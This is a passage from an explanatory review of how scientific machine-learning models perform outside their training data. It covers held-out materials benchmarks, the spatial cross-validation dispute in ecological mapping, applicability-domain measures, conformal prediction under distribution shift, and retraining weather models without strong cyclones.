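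They tuned each model's settings once, on a random sample of the whole dataset, and reused them for every task. This breaks the rule about model selection, because the sample included materials from groups they later held out. The effect is probably small, since the same settings were used for hundreds of tasks and could not have fitted any of them closely.

#### Why most tasks were easy

R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a model no better than always predicting the average, and negative for a worse one. On a random split of the Materials Project, ALIGNN had an R² of 0.996 and XGBoost 0.979. When one element was left out of training, ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 for 85% of the elements and XGBoost for 68%, although the training data contained no examples of that element bonding.

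The descriptors explain much of this. The tree models represent an element by attributes such as electronegativity, period and group, so an element left out of training still resembles elements in the training data. A model that gives each element an arbitrary label has no way to relate a new label to the others. LLM-Prop, which processes element symbols as pieces of text, did well on the random split but was the worst model on most of the ten representative left-out elements that Li and colleagues compared in detail.

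Good scores on a held-out element did not require a large model or a large dataset. Li and colleagues made a dataset of about 1,200 structures containing only the six elements from chromium to copper. When they left one of the six out of training, XGBoost scored between 0.87 and 0.93, compared with 0.93 on a random split.

Holding out all crystals of one symmetry was an even easier test, and ALIGNN scored above 0.95 on every space group. Symmetry is a poor guide to novelty because a slight stretch turns a cubic crystal into a tetragonal one, so removing all the cubic crystals leaves many nearly cubic ones in the training data. Li and colleagues then grouped crystals by overall structural similarity, which should be a harder test, but ALIGNN still scored above 0.95 on every group except one, where it scored 0.86.

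#### Where the models failed

The models failed mostly on nonmetals, especially hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen. For hydrogen and fluorine, some scores were below zero. Neither training set size nor any single property of the elements explained the pattern. Chlorine, for example, is as electronegative as some of the elements the models failed on, but ALIGNN scored above 0.96 on it.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict the first model's errors, then examined which inputs those predictions depended on. For hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen, the predicted errors depended mostly on chemical composition and much less on the arrangement of the atoms. The relation between chemistry and energy in these compounds differs from the one the first model learned from other elements, which resembles the concept shift described in the first section.

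The predictions were still of some use. ALIGNN overestimated the formation energies of hydrogen compounds fairly consistently, so a few measured compounds might be enough to correct the offset. It could also roughly rank the compounds, since its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the true values (0.9 for oxygen compounds). Random forest had the largest error of any model on the random split but was the best or second-best model on the three hardest elements.

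#### Coverage by the training data

Li and colleagues suspected that most of the "new" materials were surrounded by training data when all the inputs were considered together. A trained network converts each material into a long list of numbers, its internal representation. They compressed these lists to two dimensions using UMAP, a standard method designed to keep similar cases close together, and estimated the density of training materials around each test material. For tree models, they used the descriptors instead of an internal representation. They counted a test material as outside the training domain if this density was below a fixed threshold.

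| What they left out | Database | Test materials inside the training domain |
|---|---|---|
| Any element of the fifth period | Materials Project | 93% |
| All materials with five or more elements | Materials Project | 92% |
| Magnesium | JARVIS | 76% |
| Oxygen | JARVIS | 13% |
| Hydrogen | OQMD | 13% |

R² was close to zero for the 87% of oxygen compounds outside the domain and above 0.9 for the 13% inside it. A single held-out group can therefore test both interpolation and extrapolation, and one average score mixes the two.

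This evidence is good for groups of materials but weaker for single materials. The average error fell as the density rose, but some materials in dense areas still had large errors. Compressing the data to two dimensions also distorts distances, and the researchers chose the threshold themselves. As with the convex hull, whether a case counts as "inside" can change with the coordinates. But the researchers' explanation does not depend on UMAP alone, since the effect of extra training data also separated the easy tasks from the hard ones.

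#### More data and longer training

Developers of large models often rely on scaling laws, the observation that test error falls steadily as data, model size and computing time grow. Li and colleagues found this pattern for random splits and for held-out groups that the training data covered well, but not for the hard groups.

When XGBoost was trained without fluorine compounds, its error on them fell for about 20 rounds and then rose for the rest of training, while its error on other compounds kept falling. More data also raised the error on left-out elements. ALIGNN's error on fluorine compounds was higher after training on 100,000 materials than on 100. In OQMD, its error on hydrogen compounds grew fivefold as the training set went from 10,000 to a million materials. The model trained on 1% of the data had errors centred near zero, but the one trained on all of it systematically overestimated,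 because the extra data had fitted it more closely to chemistry that doesn't apply to hydrogen.

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, the 2023 paper on Google DeepMind's GNoME models, described "emergent out-of-distribution capabilities at scale", including accurate predictions for materials with more than four elements. Li and colleagues repeated this type of test, training on materials with up to four elements and predicting those with five or more. The error fell smoothly as the data grew, without the sudden improvement that "emergent" usually implies. It was also lower than the error on a random split. Simple boosted trees had passed the same kind of test in earlier work. GNoME's predictions for these materials may be good, but they are evidence of interpolation, since 92% of the test materials lay inside the training domain.

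Li and colleagues concentrated on formation energy, which comes from calculations and so has little noise. It depends heavily on which elements a compound contains, and elements resemble their neighbours in the periodic table. Generalising could be much harder for other properties.

### Holding out extreme values

People who search for new molecules often want a property value that no known molecule has, such as a higher density. Splitting the data by element or scaffold does not test whether a model can predict such values. Antoniuk, Zaman and colleagues (2025) instead split the data by property value in *BOOM*, a benchmark for molecular properties. They used eight calculated properties from QM9, a large collection of small molecules, and two from a set of 10,206 molecules that chemists have made. For each property, they estimated how common each value is and held out the molecules with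 the rarest values, usually those at the two ends of the scale. They held out 10% of QM9 and 1,000 molecules from the smaller set. A random sample of the remaining molecules served as the in-distribution test.

None of the 15 models tested did well on all ten properties. Even the best had an average error about three times as large on the extreme molecules as on the ordinary ones. Some models came close to their ordinary accuracy on density, heat capacity and a few other properties. None did so on four properties that depend on the arrangement of the electrons, perhaps because the models' inputs do not describe the electrons explicitly. The models that failed typically placed an extreme molecule at the correct end of the scale, but predicted a value near the limit of the training range.

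How a model represents a molecule strongly affected its error on the extreme molecules. For density, models that use the three-dimensional positions of the atoms had about twice their ordinary error on these molecules, and models that read the molecule as a string of text had about seven times their ordinary error.

Pretraining on large collections of molecules, which developers often expect to make models more general, left the average error of three chemical foundation models on extreme molecules almost unchanged. It cut their error on ordinary, in-distribution molecules by 31%, 35% and 12%. Pretraining on a different property helped when that property was strongly correlated with the target, but made predictions worse when the correlation was below 0.35.

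Antoniuk and colleagues tuned one of the models for extreme molecules, which cut its error on them by 60% for density and 50% for zero-point vibrational energy. But they chose the settings by their error on the extreme test set, so these figures are the largest reductions possible with the settings they tried. Choosing the settings on a separate group of extreme molecules would have given a fair estimate.

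When researchers split by outcome, part of the gap in error between ordinary and extreme molecules may also come from the selection itself rather than from a failure to extrapolate. Splitting by input does not have this side effect. Suppose two molecules with true values of 9 and 11 differ only in a feature that the model does not receive. If the researcher holds out everything above 10, the model trains only on the 9, predicts 9 for both, and is off by 2 on the held-out molecule. If it had trained on both, it would have predicted 10 and been off by 1. Noise in measured values has the same effect, so even a model with the correct law would tend to underestimate the highest measurements. Most of the BOOM tasks use calculated values, so noise matters little there, but missing inputs may still matter.

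Some newer methods target extreme values. Segal and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns*, predict by analogy between training and test cases. Their method identified three times as many of the materials beyond the training range and 2.5 times as many of the molecules. In BOOM, a simpler remedy, adding some extreme molecules to the training set, also worked for seven of the eight QM9 properties. This is a sensible way to build a useful model, but it no longer tests the model on a range without training data.

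### The dispute over ecological maps

Ecologists map forest biomass, soils or species by training a model on measured locations, then running it on every pixel. Nearby places tend to be alike, which statisticians call spatial autocorrelation, so a random split gives most test pixels a near-copy in the training set.

Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020) showed how much this can matter in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*. They estimated the biomass in pixels one kilometre wide from inventories of 11.8 million trees in central Africa, and trained a random forest to predict it from satellite images, climate, terrain and soil. Biomass was correlated over distances of up to about 120 km, so for the spatial test they grouped the pixels into 44 clusters up to 150 km across. R² here is the squared correlation between predictions and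 observations.

| Method | R² | Typical error (tonnes per hectare) |
|---|---|---|
| Random tenfold split | 0.53 | 56.5 |
| 44 spatial clusters, each left out in turn | 0.14 | 77.5 |
| Always predicting the training average | – | 82 |

Ploton and colleagues also tested single pixels after removing all the training pixels within a given radius. R² was about 0.50 with no removal, about 0.15 at 50 km, and practically zero beyond 100 km. They discarded any test pixel whose conditions fell outside the range of the remaining training data, so unfamiliar climates or satellite readings do not explain the drop.

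A random forest given only each pixel's longitude and latitude predicted biomass about as well as the full model. The satellite and climate variables were also enough to locate a pixel to within about 25 km. The full model had apparently used these variables to infer roughly where a pixel was, then predicted the biomass found nearby. Ploton and colleagues found the same pattern in a published world map of soil nematodes (tiny worms). The original model had an R² of 0.86, and a model given only coordinates reached 0.8.

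Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021) replied in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. A map's accuracy is its average error over all its pixels, many of which lie close to a measured site. Leaving out large blocks forces the model to predict far from any data, which the map may rarely require, so the estimated error is too high. In their simulations the overestimate was severe when the samples were spread randomly or nearly so. They recommended testing on a probability sample, in which surveyors choose sites at random so that every place has a known chance of selection. The average error at these sites is an unbiased estimate of the map's error, even when neighbouring places are alike.

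#### Two different questions

The two sides were estimating different things, since a random split estimates the error close to existing samples and holding out large blocks estimates the error far from them. *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches* (2023) also distinguishes a predictive model's performance from a map's accuracy.

The figures from central Africa illustrate this. Suppose that 90% of a map's pixels are near sample plots, with a typical error of 56.5 tonnes per hectare, and 10% are more than 100 km away, with an error of 82. Averaging the squared errors over the map gives an overall error of 59.5. If the shares are reversed, the overall error is 79.8. The random split gives 56.5 for both maps and the clusters give 77.5 for both, because neither method takes account of the area to be mapped. Each estimate is therefore nearly right for only one map, the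 random split for the first and the clusters for the second.

Both sides agreed that a random split makes a map look too accurate when samples are clustered, as they usually are in ecology. The simulations by Wadoux and colleagues also showed this. All four researchers behind that paper went on to study the problem in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation* (2022), with de Bruin as lead author.

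#### Where the dispute stands in 2026

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026) repeated and extended the simulation from the 2021 paper in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*. They predicted forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin from 28 variables, using simulated true values for every pixel so they could calculate the real error of each map. They placed the training samples in four ways, repeating each 100 times: at random, with some areas missing, in tight clusters, and entirely outside the region to be mapped.

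The random split worked well for random samples but underestimated the error for the other three designs. Blocks put test points farther from the training points than the map required in every design except the one with a new region. Linnenbrink and colleagues favour a method between the two, which they helped to develop. It measures how far each pixel of the map lies from its nearest sample, then divides the samples so that test points lie at similar distances from the training points. The result resembles a random split when the samples are random and blocks when the map covers a distant region. In the simulation, the method gave reliable estimates for the first three designs.

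*Aligning Validation with Deployment in Spatial Prediction* (2026) pursues the same goal with the reweighting described in the previous section. It keeps the test cases but weights them so that their environmental conditions and distances match those of the whole map. As before, the estimate is approximately unbiased provided that the test cases cover the conditions on the map.

Both sides of the dispute accept a probability sample as the best evidence, and neither now seems to defend one method for every map. Published studies are more divided. *A case study of hybrid statistical models for analyzing spatio-temporal effects* (2026), which models historical maps of a German county, divides the county into four sections and leaves out each in turn. *Crowdsourced biodiversity monitoring fills gaps in global plant trait mapping* (2026) also uses spatial cross-validation. Linnenbrink and colleagues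 point to other recent studies that cite the 2021 paper to justify a random split, even though it warns about bunched samples.

The objection to blocks applies to estimating a map's accuracy within the sampled area, but not to claiming that a model works in a new region, where the task is to predict far from the data. Blocks can still underestimate the error in a new region. When Linnenbrink and colleagues moved the model to a region with no samples, both blocks and their own method did so, because parts of the region had conditions unlike any in the training data. The estimates were closer to the true error when the researchers counted only the pixels that resembled the training data, which requires a way to measure resemblance.

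## Measuring how far a new case lies from the training data

To pick out the map pixels that resemble the training data, researchers need a way to measure resemblance. Most such measures use only the inputs of a new case, which are often easier to collect than the outcome. Some also use the model's prediction, but none requires an outcome from the new regime. They show how unusual a case is, which researchers use as a stand-in for the error they can't yet measure.

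### The applicability domain in chemistry

Chemists faced this problem early, because companies and regulators want to know whether a substance is harmful without testing it on animals. A quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) model predicts a molecule's activity from descriptors, which are numbers that describe its structure, such as its weight. A model fitted to a few hundred molecules may be useless for others, so chemists try to state its applicability domain, the range of molecules for which its predictions are reliable. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* quotes a common definition, under which chemists should ideally predict within the domain "by interpolation not extrapolation".

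Since 2004, international principles have held that a model for regulatory use should have a defined domain, but there is no standard method for defining one. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of chemicals that disrupt thyroid hormones, found that 32 of the models, about 37%, had no explicitly defined domain.

### Ranges, leverage, neighbours and density

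The simplest domain is a bounding box. A new molecule is inside if each of its descriptors lies between the smallest and largest values of that descriptor in the training data. The box ignores combinations of descriptors, so if the training data include heavy molecules and fat-soluble ones but none that are both, a heavy, fat-soluble molecule still counts as inside.

Leverage measures how far a case lies from the centre of the training data, allowing for how widely the data spread in each direction:

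h = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here x lists the new case's descriptors and X is the table of training descriptors, with a 1 added for each case to represent the model's constant term. The usual warning limit is 3(p+1)/n, for p descriptors and n training cases. *Development of a QSAR model for predicting PPARα activation by PFAS*, a study of a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, combines this limit with a bounding box.

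With one descriptor, the formula becomes h = 1/n + (x − x̄)²/Σ(xᵢ − x̄)², where x̄ is the training average. Suppose the training inputs are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Their average is 3, their squared deviations sum to 10, and the warning limit is 3 × 2/5 = 1.2. A new case at 5 scores 1/5 + 4/10 = 0.6 and passes. A case at 8 scores 1/5 + 25/10 = 2.7 and fails. A case at 6 scores 1/5 + 9/10 = 1.1 and passes, although it is outside the training range.

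If the true relation is a straight line and the measurements have random noise with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the fitted line at x is σ√h, where h is the leverage at x. This interpretation holds only if the relation is still linear at x. Leverage also doesn't detect gaps in the training data. If the training inputs are 1, 2, 8 and 9, leverage is lowest at 5, where there are no data.

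Distance to the nearest training cases handles gaps better. After putting the descriptors on a common scale, the chemist averages the distances to the k nearest training cases:

D(x) = (1/k) Σ ‖x − x₍ⱼ₎‖, for j = 1 to k

A common cutoff is the 95th percentile of the training cases' scores. In the gap example with k = 1, every training case scores 1, so the cutoff is 1. The case at 5 scores 3, so the method flags it.

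Density measures also take account of how many training cases are nearby. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, place a small hump over each training case, add the humps to get a density, and compute

d(x) = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any training case)

The score is 0 where the data are densest and 1 where no hump reaches. The humps have a limited width, so every case out of reach scores exactly 1, however far away it is. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) builds cutoffs of this kind into released models for 33 materials properties, so users get an "inside" or "outside" label with each prediction.

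### How well the measures find bad predictions

Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013), in *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, compared 13 measures on one QSAR model, which predicts how strongly a substance builds up in living things. The model used five descriptors and was trained on 378 molecules and tested on 95. Six test predictions were off by more than two standard errors. The table shows, for some of the measures, how many of those six each one excluded.

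| Measure | Test molecules excluded | Bad predictions among them (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Bounding box | 0 | 0 |
| Mahalanobis distance (same ranking as leverage) | 6 | 0 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 2 |
| Five nearest neighbours | 8 | 1 |
| Sahigara and colleagues' neighbour method | 4 | 1 |
| Density with an optimised Gaussian hump | 29 | 4 |

Even the best result in the table is modest. It required excluding 29 molecules, 25 of which had acceptable predictions, and excluding 29 at random would have caught about two of the six. But the model did about as well on the test molecules as on the training ones, so most of the test molecules were probably ordinary cases whose errors had little to do with distance.

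Schultz and colleagues tested their density score on harder cases by leaving out whole clusters of training data. They used five datasets and four types of model, and counted a prediction as reliable if it beat always guessing the average. When they grouped cases with similar scores, one cutoff perfectly separated the reliable groups from the unreliable ones in 16 of the 20 combinations of dataset and model. However, they chose each cutoff using the same groups, which they warn can lead to overfitting.

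Single predictions were harder to sort. In seven of the 20 combinations, the cutoff with the best balance of precision and recall accepted practically every case. The score was also far better at separating useful predictions from useless ones than at separating very accurate predictions from fairly accurate ones. On an artificial dataset, 93% of the accepted predictions met the original standard, but only 19% met one a hundred times tighter.

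### The area of applicability of a map

Meyer and Pebesma (2020), in *Predicting into unknown space*, adapted the idea to maps. They define the area of applicability as the area where a model's cross-validation error holds on average. They first scale the input variables and multiply each by its importance in the trained model, so that a variable the model barely uses can't make a pixel look unfamiliar. For each pixel they then find the distance d to the nearest training sample and divide it by d̄, the average distance between training samples:

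dissimilarity index = d / d̄

The researchers set the cutoff using the cross-validation. They compute the index for each training sample from its nearest sample in a different fold (part of the split), and the cutoff is the 95th percentile of these values. A pixel is outside the area if it is further from the data than nearly all the test cases were when the researchers estimated the error.

Meyer and Pebesma tested this on 972 simulated maps of Europe in which they knew the true value everywhere. Inside the area, the true error matched the cross-validation error on average. In one example, with outcomes between 0 and 1, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

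The area changes with the type of split. In another example, with samples in tight clusters, a random split gave an error of 0.021 and a much smaller area, where the true error was 0.024. Leaving out whole clusters gave an error of 0.039 and a larger area, where the true error was 0.043. Both estimates were nearly right for their own areas, so even a random split of clustered samples can give a fair estimate if the map covers only places close to the samples.

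These simulations favoured the method because the outcome depended entirely on climate variables that the model received. Meyer and Pebesma expect a weaker link between the index and the error where the inputs explain less of the outcome. The index also depends on arbitrary choices, such as whether to take the logarithm of an input, which would hardly affect a random forest's predictions but could change the area of applicability a lot. A single outlying training sample also makes the cases around it count as familiar. *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software for the method that also counts the training samples within the cutoff distance of each new case.

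### Disagreement between models

Another approach is to train several models on the same task and treat their disagreement as a warning. In Meyer and Pebesma's first example, the dissimilarity index correlated with the true error at 0.71, but the spread among the predictions of the random forest's trees had a very different pattern from the errors. A tree predicts averages of training outcomes, so beyond the last training case each tree keeps returning the value it gives at the edge of the data, and the spread stops growing however large the error becomes.

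Models can agree closely on a case far from their training data and still all be wrong. Suppose ten researchers each fit the constant-period pendulum model to 1,000 random swings below 20 degrees. Their predicted periods for a 90-degree swing will differ by about 0.007%, but all ten will be about 15% too low because the model they share leaves out the effect of amplitude on the period.

Disagreement between the models in an ensemble is still useful when they extrapolate in different ways. *Conformal Uncertainty Quantification Guarantees for Neural Operators* (2026) notes that researchers have used ensembles to find regions of high error under distribution shift in neural operators, which are networks that learn to solve physical equations. The size of the disagreement is a less reliable measure of error. Schultz and colleagues found that error bars derived from ensembles generally became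 less accurate as cases moved away from the training data.

### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction puts an interval around a prediction and guarantees how often such intervals contain the true outcome. It works with any model and any distribution of data. In the simplest version, a researcher trains the model on one part of the data and measures its errors on another part, the calibration set. With 99 calibration cases and a target of 90% coverage, the researcher sorts the errors by size and calls the 90th smallest q. The interval for a new case is the prediction plus or minus q.

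The guarantee relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the smallest 90. The 90% is an average over all cases and possible calibration sets, so coverage can be much lower for some kinds of case, and it can also fall below 90% with an unlucky calibration set. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reported 89.11% coverage with 200 calibration cases, a shortfall well within normal variation.

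If the new case comes from another regime, its error is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration errors. For the constant-period pendulum model, calibration on swings below 20 degrees gives an interval of about 2.012 ± 0.007 seconds. The real period at 90 degrees is 2.37 seconds, which differs from the prediction by about fifty times the interval's half-width.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, measured a smaller drop in coverage on 1,503 recordings of noise from aircraft wing sections. Intervals meant to contain 90% of outcomes contained 90.2% in an ordinary test, but 82.2% when the researchers drew the test cases so that some conditions became more common.

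They also gave a correction that weights each calibration error by P_te(x)/P_tr(x), the ratio from the theory of reweighting. With the true weights, coverage rose to 90.8%. The correction assumes a pure covariate shift, training inputs that cover the new ones, and a ratio that the researcher knows or can estimate accurately. Most moves to a new regime violate the second condition. Even when it holds, a case that is rare in the training data gets a very large weight, and if that weight exceeds a tenth of the total, the 90% interval becomes infinitely wide, which is valid but of no practical use.

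A more general result needs no weights. *Split Conformal Prediction in the Function Space with Neural Operators* (2025) uses it in the form

coverage ≥ 1 − α − TV

where 1 − α is the target and TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. If the new regime lies wholly outside the old one, TV is 1 and the guaranteed coverage is zero.

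### Scoring the input and the prediction together

Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust* (ICLR 2026), score how plausible the input and the model's prediction are as a pair, whereas the measures so far use the input, several models' predictions, or past errors. They train a diffusion model, the type of model behind many image generators, on the pairs of inputs and true outcomes in the training data. The original model predicts y_pred for a new input x, and the diffusion model estimates log p(x, y_pred), the log-likelihood of the pair. *Towards a Certificate of Trust* flags a case if its score is more than 1.5 standard deviations below the median score of a small sample of training cases.

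The table shows the results on five scientific tasks. The third column is the share of all test cases that passed the check despite a large error. The last column, AUROC, is the probability that the method scores a badly predicted case as more suspicious than a well-predicted one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Task | New conditions in the test | Passed but badly predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
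| Wave equation | Wider range of starting waves | 4.0% | 0.936 |
| Fluid flow, trained on one family | Five other families of flow | 0.1% | 0.999 |
| Fluid flow, trained on three families | Three other families of flow | 0.9% | 0.992 |
| Humidity, trained on South America | Australia, Africa and Asia | 3.4% | 0.992 |
| Brain tumour outlines | Other tumour grade, scan type or viewing angle | 7.7% | 0.808 |

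Scoring the input together with the model's prediction worked much better than scoring the input alone. On the model trained on three families of flow, the full method classified 95% of cases correctly, compared with 40% for the input alone. The input-only score was highest for a family that was familiar from training but on which the model made its largest errors. Flows in that family were chaotic, and the 18,000 training simulations were too few to learn them. Four other scores computed from the same joint diffusion model did nearly as well as the likelihood, with average AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.93 against 0.945. On the wave equation, a standard method that randomly switches off parts of the network and measures how much the predictions disagree reached an AUROC of at most 0.64.

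Some of these figures overstate how well the method works. Continents and families of flow differ so much that a score can reach a high AUROC just by telling the groups apart. For the model trained on three families, the researchers set the cutoff using only the two it had learned well. A user who didn't know about the failure on the third would probably have included it and set a looser cutoff. Raonić and colleagues also support the score with an approximate inequality, under which a likely pair has a small error "with high probability". That probability refers to cases drawn from the training distribution, so the inequality guarantees nothing in a new regime. The scores can't be compared between models, since one of their networks had both higher likelihoods and larger errors than two others.

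### When distance does not predict error

A distance limits the error only together with a limit on how fast the error can change. If x₀ is the nearest training case and the error changes by at most L per unit of distance, then

error(x) ≤ error(x₀) + L·‖x − x₀‖

Distance measures give ‖x − x₀‖, but L depends on the true law between the two cases, so researchers have to make assumptions about it, much as the theorems on extrapolation assume smoothness. For many systems L seems to be moderate. *QT-Net* (2026), a study of machine learning for atoms and molecules, found that error rose with distance from the training set in every model configuration. The tests with left-out elements showed a similar link between density and average error.

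An abrupt change makes L very large. Suppose a model predicts the volume of a kilogram of water at normal pressure, and its training data cover every whole degree from 1 to 99 °C. At 101 °C the water is steam and takes up about 1,600 times as much space, yet this case is only two degrees from the nearest training case. Its leverage is 0.04, below the warning limit of 0.06, and a leverage check would accept any temperature up to about 114 °C. A bounding box rejects 101 °C, but it also rejects 99.5 °C, where the model would be accurate.

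A model can fail on cases close to its training data even when the true function has no jump. Raonić and colleagues trained a network on 5,000 points spread evenly between −1 and 1, using a function that oscillates slowly for negative inputs and very fast for positive ones. The network learned the slow half but predicted roughly the average on the fast half, although the training data were just as dense there.

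Distance also does not detect a concept shift. After the unrecorded change to the pendulum's rod, the amplitudes look the same as before, so every measure in this section would place the new swings close to the training data.

A model can also predict accurately far from its training data. In the exoplanet test, the straight-line fit stayed accurate on the farther planets and the neural network did not, although both used the same logarithmic inputs and any distance computed from those inputs was therefore the same for both. On a dataset of molecular solubility, Segal and colleagues found that their method made good predictions beyond the range of training values, while three standard models did not. Meyer and Pebesma accept that a high dissimilarity index doesn't always mean a large error, but they exclude pixels with a high index because the error there is unknown.

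Researchers have to measure how error grows with distance for each kind of problem. *CaliPPer* (2026), a tool for models that predict whether molecules such as immune receptors bind their targets, uses this relationship to estimate a model's accuracy on cases whose outcomes are unknown. The method requires the relationship to hold across test sets, data splits and models. Checking this requires known outcomes for cases as far from the training data as the new ones. Researchers can get some of these by training the model without a whole regime and then testing it on that regime.

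## Retraining a model with a regime removed

A model may do badly on a held-out regime because its training data lacked that regime, because the regime is hard to predict even with plenty of examples, or both. Researchers can separate these explanations by training the same model on several versions of the data and comparing the results on the same test cases.

### The design and its control

The experiment needs at least three versions of the model. The first is trained on all the data, and the second on everything except the regime of interest. The third, the random-removal control, is trained on the same amount of data as the second but keeps every example of the regime. Without this control, researchers could mistake the effect of a smaller dataset for the effect of a missing regime.

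Suppose the errors on the removed regime are 2.0 for the full version, 2.2 for the control and 6.0 for the version trained without the regime. Having less data accounts for 0.2 of the 4.0 increase, and lacking the regime accounts for the other 3.8. If the full version's error had been 5.8, removing the regime would have made little difference, because the model would predict it poorly even with examples.

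All versions of the model need the same architecture and settings, and no test case can appear in any training set. Training starts from random parameter values, so two networks trained on the same data differ by chance. Each version therefore has to be trained several times.

### A weather model that never trained on strong cyclones

*Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead. It forecasts several days ahead by using each prediction as the next input. FourCastNet is trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical model.

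Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, range from Category 1 to Category 5. Stronger storms have lower air pressure at their centres. Sun and colleagues took the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015 and removed every snapshot in which the pressure fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics, along with the two snapshots before it. This removed 25% of the data and roughly all cyclones of Category 3 and above. For the random-removal control, they removed the same number of snapshots from each season, none containing a strong cyclone. They also made two further versions, each without the strong cyclones of just one ocean basin.

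| Training set | Snapshots removed | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|---|
| Full | None | Storms strengthen, but somewhat too little |
| Random removal | 25%, none with a strong cyclone | About the same as the full version |
| No strong cyclones | 25% | Storms weaken or soon stop strengthening |
| None in the Western Pacific | About 13% | Pacific storms strengthen, less than in the full version |
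| None in the North Atlantic | About 2% | Atlantic storms strengthen, less than in the full version |

They trained each version from five random starting points, giving 25 models, and tested them on the 20 cyclones from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure in ERA5 stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours. They call these Category 5, but their definition is stricter than the official one, so the real number of Category 5 cyclones in those years was higher. For each storm and model, they ran 51 forecasts from slightly different starting conditions.

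Hurricane Lee illustrates the result. In 2023, its winds strengthened by 140 km/h in 24 hours. Almost all the forecasts from the full and random-removal versions predicted that its pressure would fall below 970 hPa, but about a day later than it did. All 255 forecasts from the version trained without strong cyclones predicted that Lee would weaken and then strengthen very slowly, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. As with the pendulum models in the previous section, agreement among the forecasts did not mean they were right.

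The pattern was the same across all 20 storms. When the forecast began a day before a storm crossed the 988 hPa threshold, the version trained without strong cyclones had some skill on the first day, but the predicted strengthening then slowed sharply near the threshold. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, the model predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range it had trained on. None of its forecasts realistically reached the lowest pressures observed. A few reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

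The control did about as well as the full version, so the smaller dataset does not explain the failure. The control's dataset kept every strong cyclone, which raised their share of the snapshots from a quarter to a third and may have given it a slight advantage on strong storms. But the full version, without this advantage, also predicted that these storms would strengthen.

The version trained without strong cyclones matched the other two on global weather, on the tracks of the Category 5 storms and on the strength of Category 1 and 2 storms. A standard evaluation would therefore not have revealed the problem.

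### Why strong storms elsewhere did not help

The training data without strong cyclones still included many pressures below 988 hPa, because winter storms in the middle latitudes often reach pressures that low. A bounding box on global pressure would have put most Category 5 cyclones inside the applicability domain.

Tropical cyclones get their energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and their winds are strongest near the centre. Mid-latitude storms grow from temperature contrasts between air masses. In the tropics, winds strengthen as pressure falls, but in the middle latitudes the link is much looser, and low pressure often comes with light winds. Sun and colleagues think the examples did not transfer because the network predicts from the whole state of the atmosphere, and the same low pressure comes with a different pattern of winds in each region.

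Training on strong tropical cyclones from another ocean helped more. The version trained without strong Western Pacific cyclones predicted strengthening in all 13 Pacific test storms and forecast three of them about as well as the full version did. The version trained without strong Atlantic cyclones also predicted strengthening in every Atlantic test storm. Both did much better than the version trained without any strong cyclones, but overall not as well as the full version.

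Sun and colleagues suggest that the remaining gap may be due to having fewer strong cyclones to train on. This is plausible for the Pacific version, which lost about half of the snapshots with strong cyclones, but less convincing for the Atlantic version, which lost only about 9% of them. Differences between the oceans may also matter. Another control could test their explanation by removing the same number of strong cyclones at random from all oceans.

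They also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical balance. In a real cyclone, the inward force from the pressure difference balances the outward forces on the rotating air. Forecasts from both the full version and the version trained without strong cyclones broke this balance within about 200 km of the centre. The full version could predict strong cyclones anyway, so adding the balance as a constraint might not help the other version predict them.

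### The Dubai rainfall of April 2024

The transfer between oceans suggested that when a weather model correctly predicts an event with no local precedent, it may have learned from equally strong events elsewhere rather than extrapolated from weaker local ones. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) calls this learning from events elsewhere translocation.

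One test case is the storm that flooded Dubai on 16 April 2024. *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates*, by Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier, reports that 144 mm fell at the city's airport, about a year and a half's worth of rain. In ERA5, the dataset the models are trained on, the peak was 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a 100 km square around the city. The highest value for that square in the training data was 33 mm.

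Two AI models, Google DeepMind's GraphCast and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' AIFS, predicted more than 50 mm five days ahead. A third, FuXi, predicted about 25 mm at five days but 44 mm at one day. FuXi's one-day forecast exceeded the local record, so the rarity of the event cannot be the main reason its five-day forecast was low. Sun and colleagues attribute the low forecast mostly to smoothing, in which such models tend to lose fine detail at longer lead times.

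The storm was less unusual on a larger scale, because the training data contained many storms of the same type between 20 and 50 degrees north with as much rain or more. Sun and colleagues would ideally have tested whether GraphCast relied on these storms by retraining it from scratch without them, but this required too much computation. They instead continued training the finished model on data for 2008 to 2017, after capping the rainfall of similar storms outside the Dubai area at 30 mm per 12 hours. They left the Dubai data unchanged.

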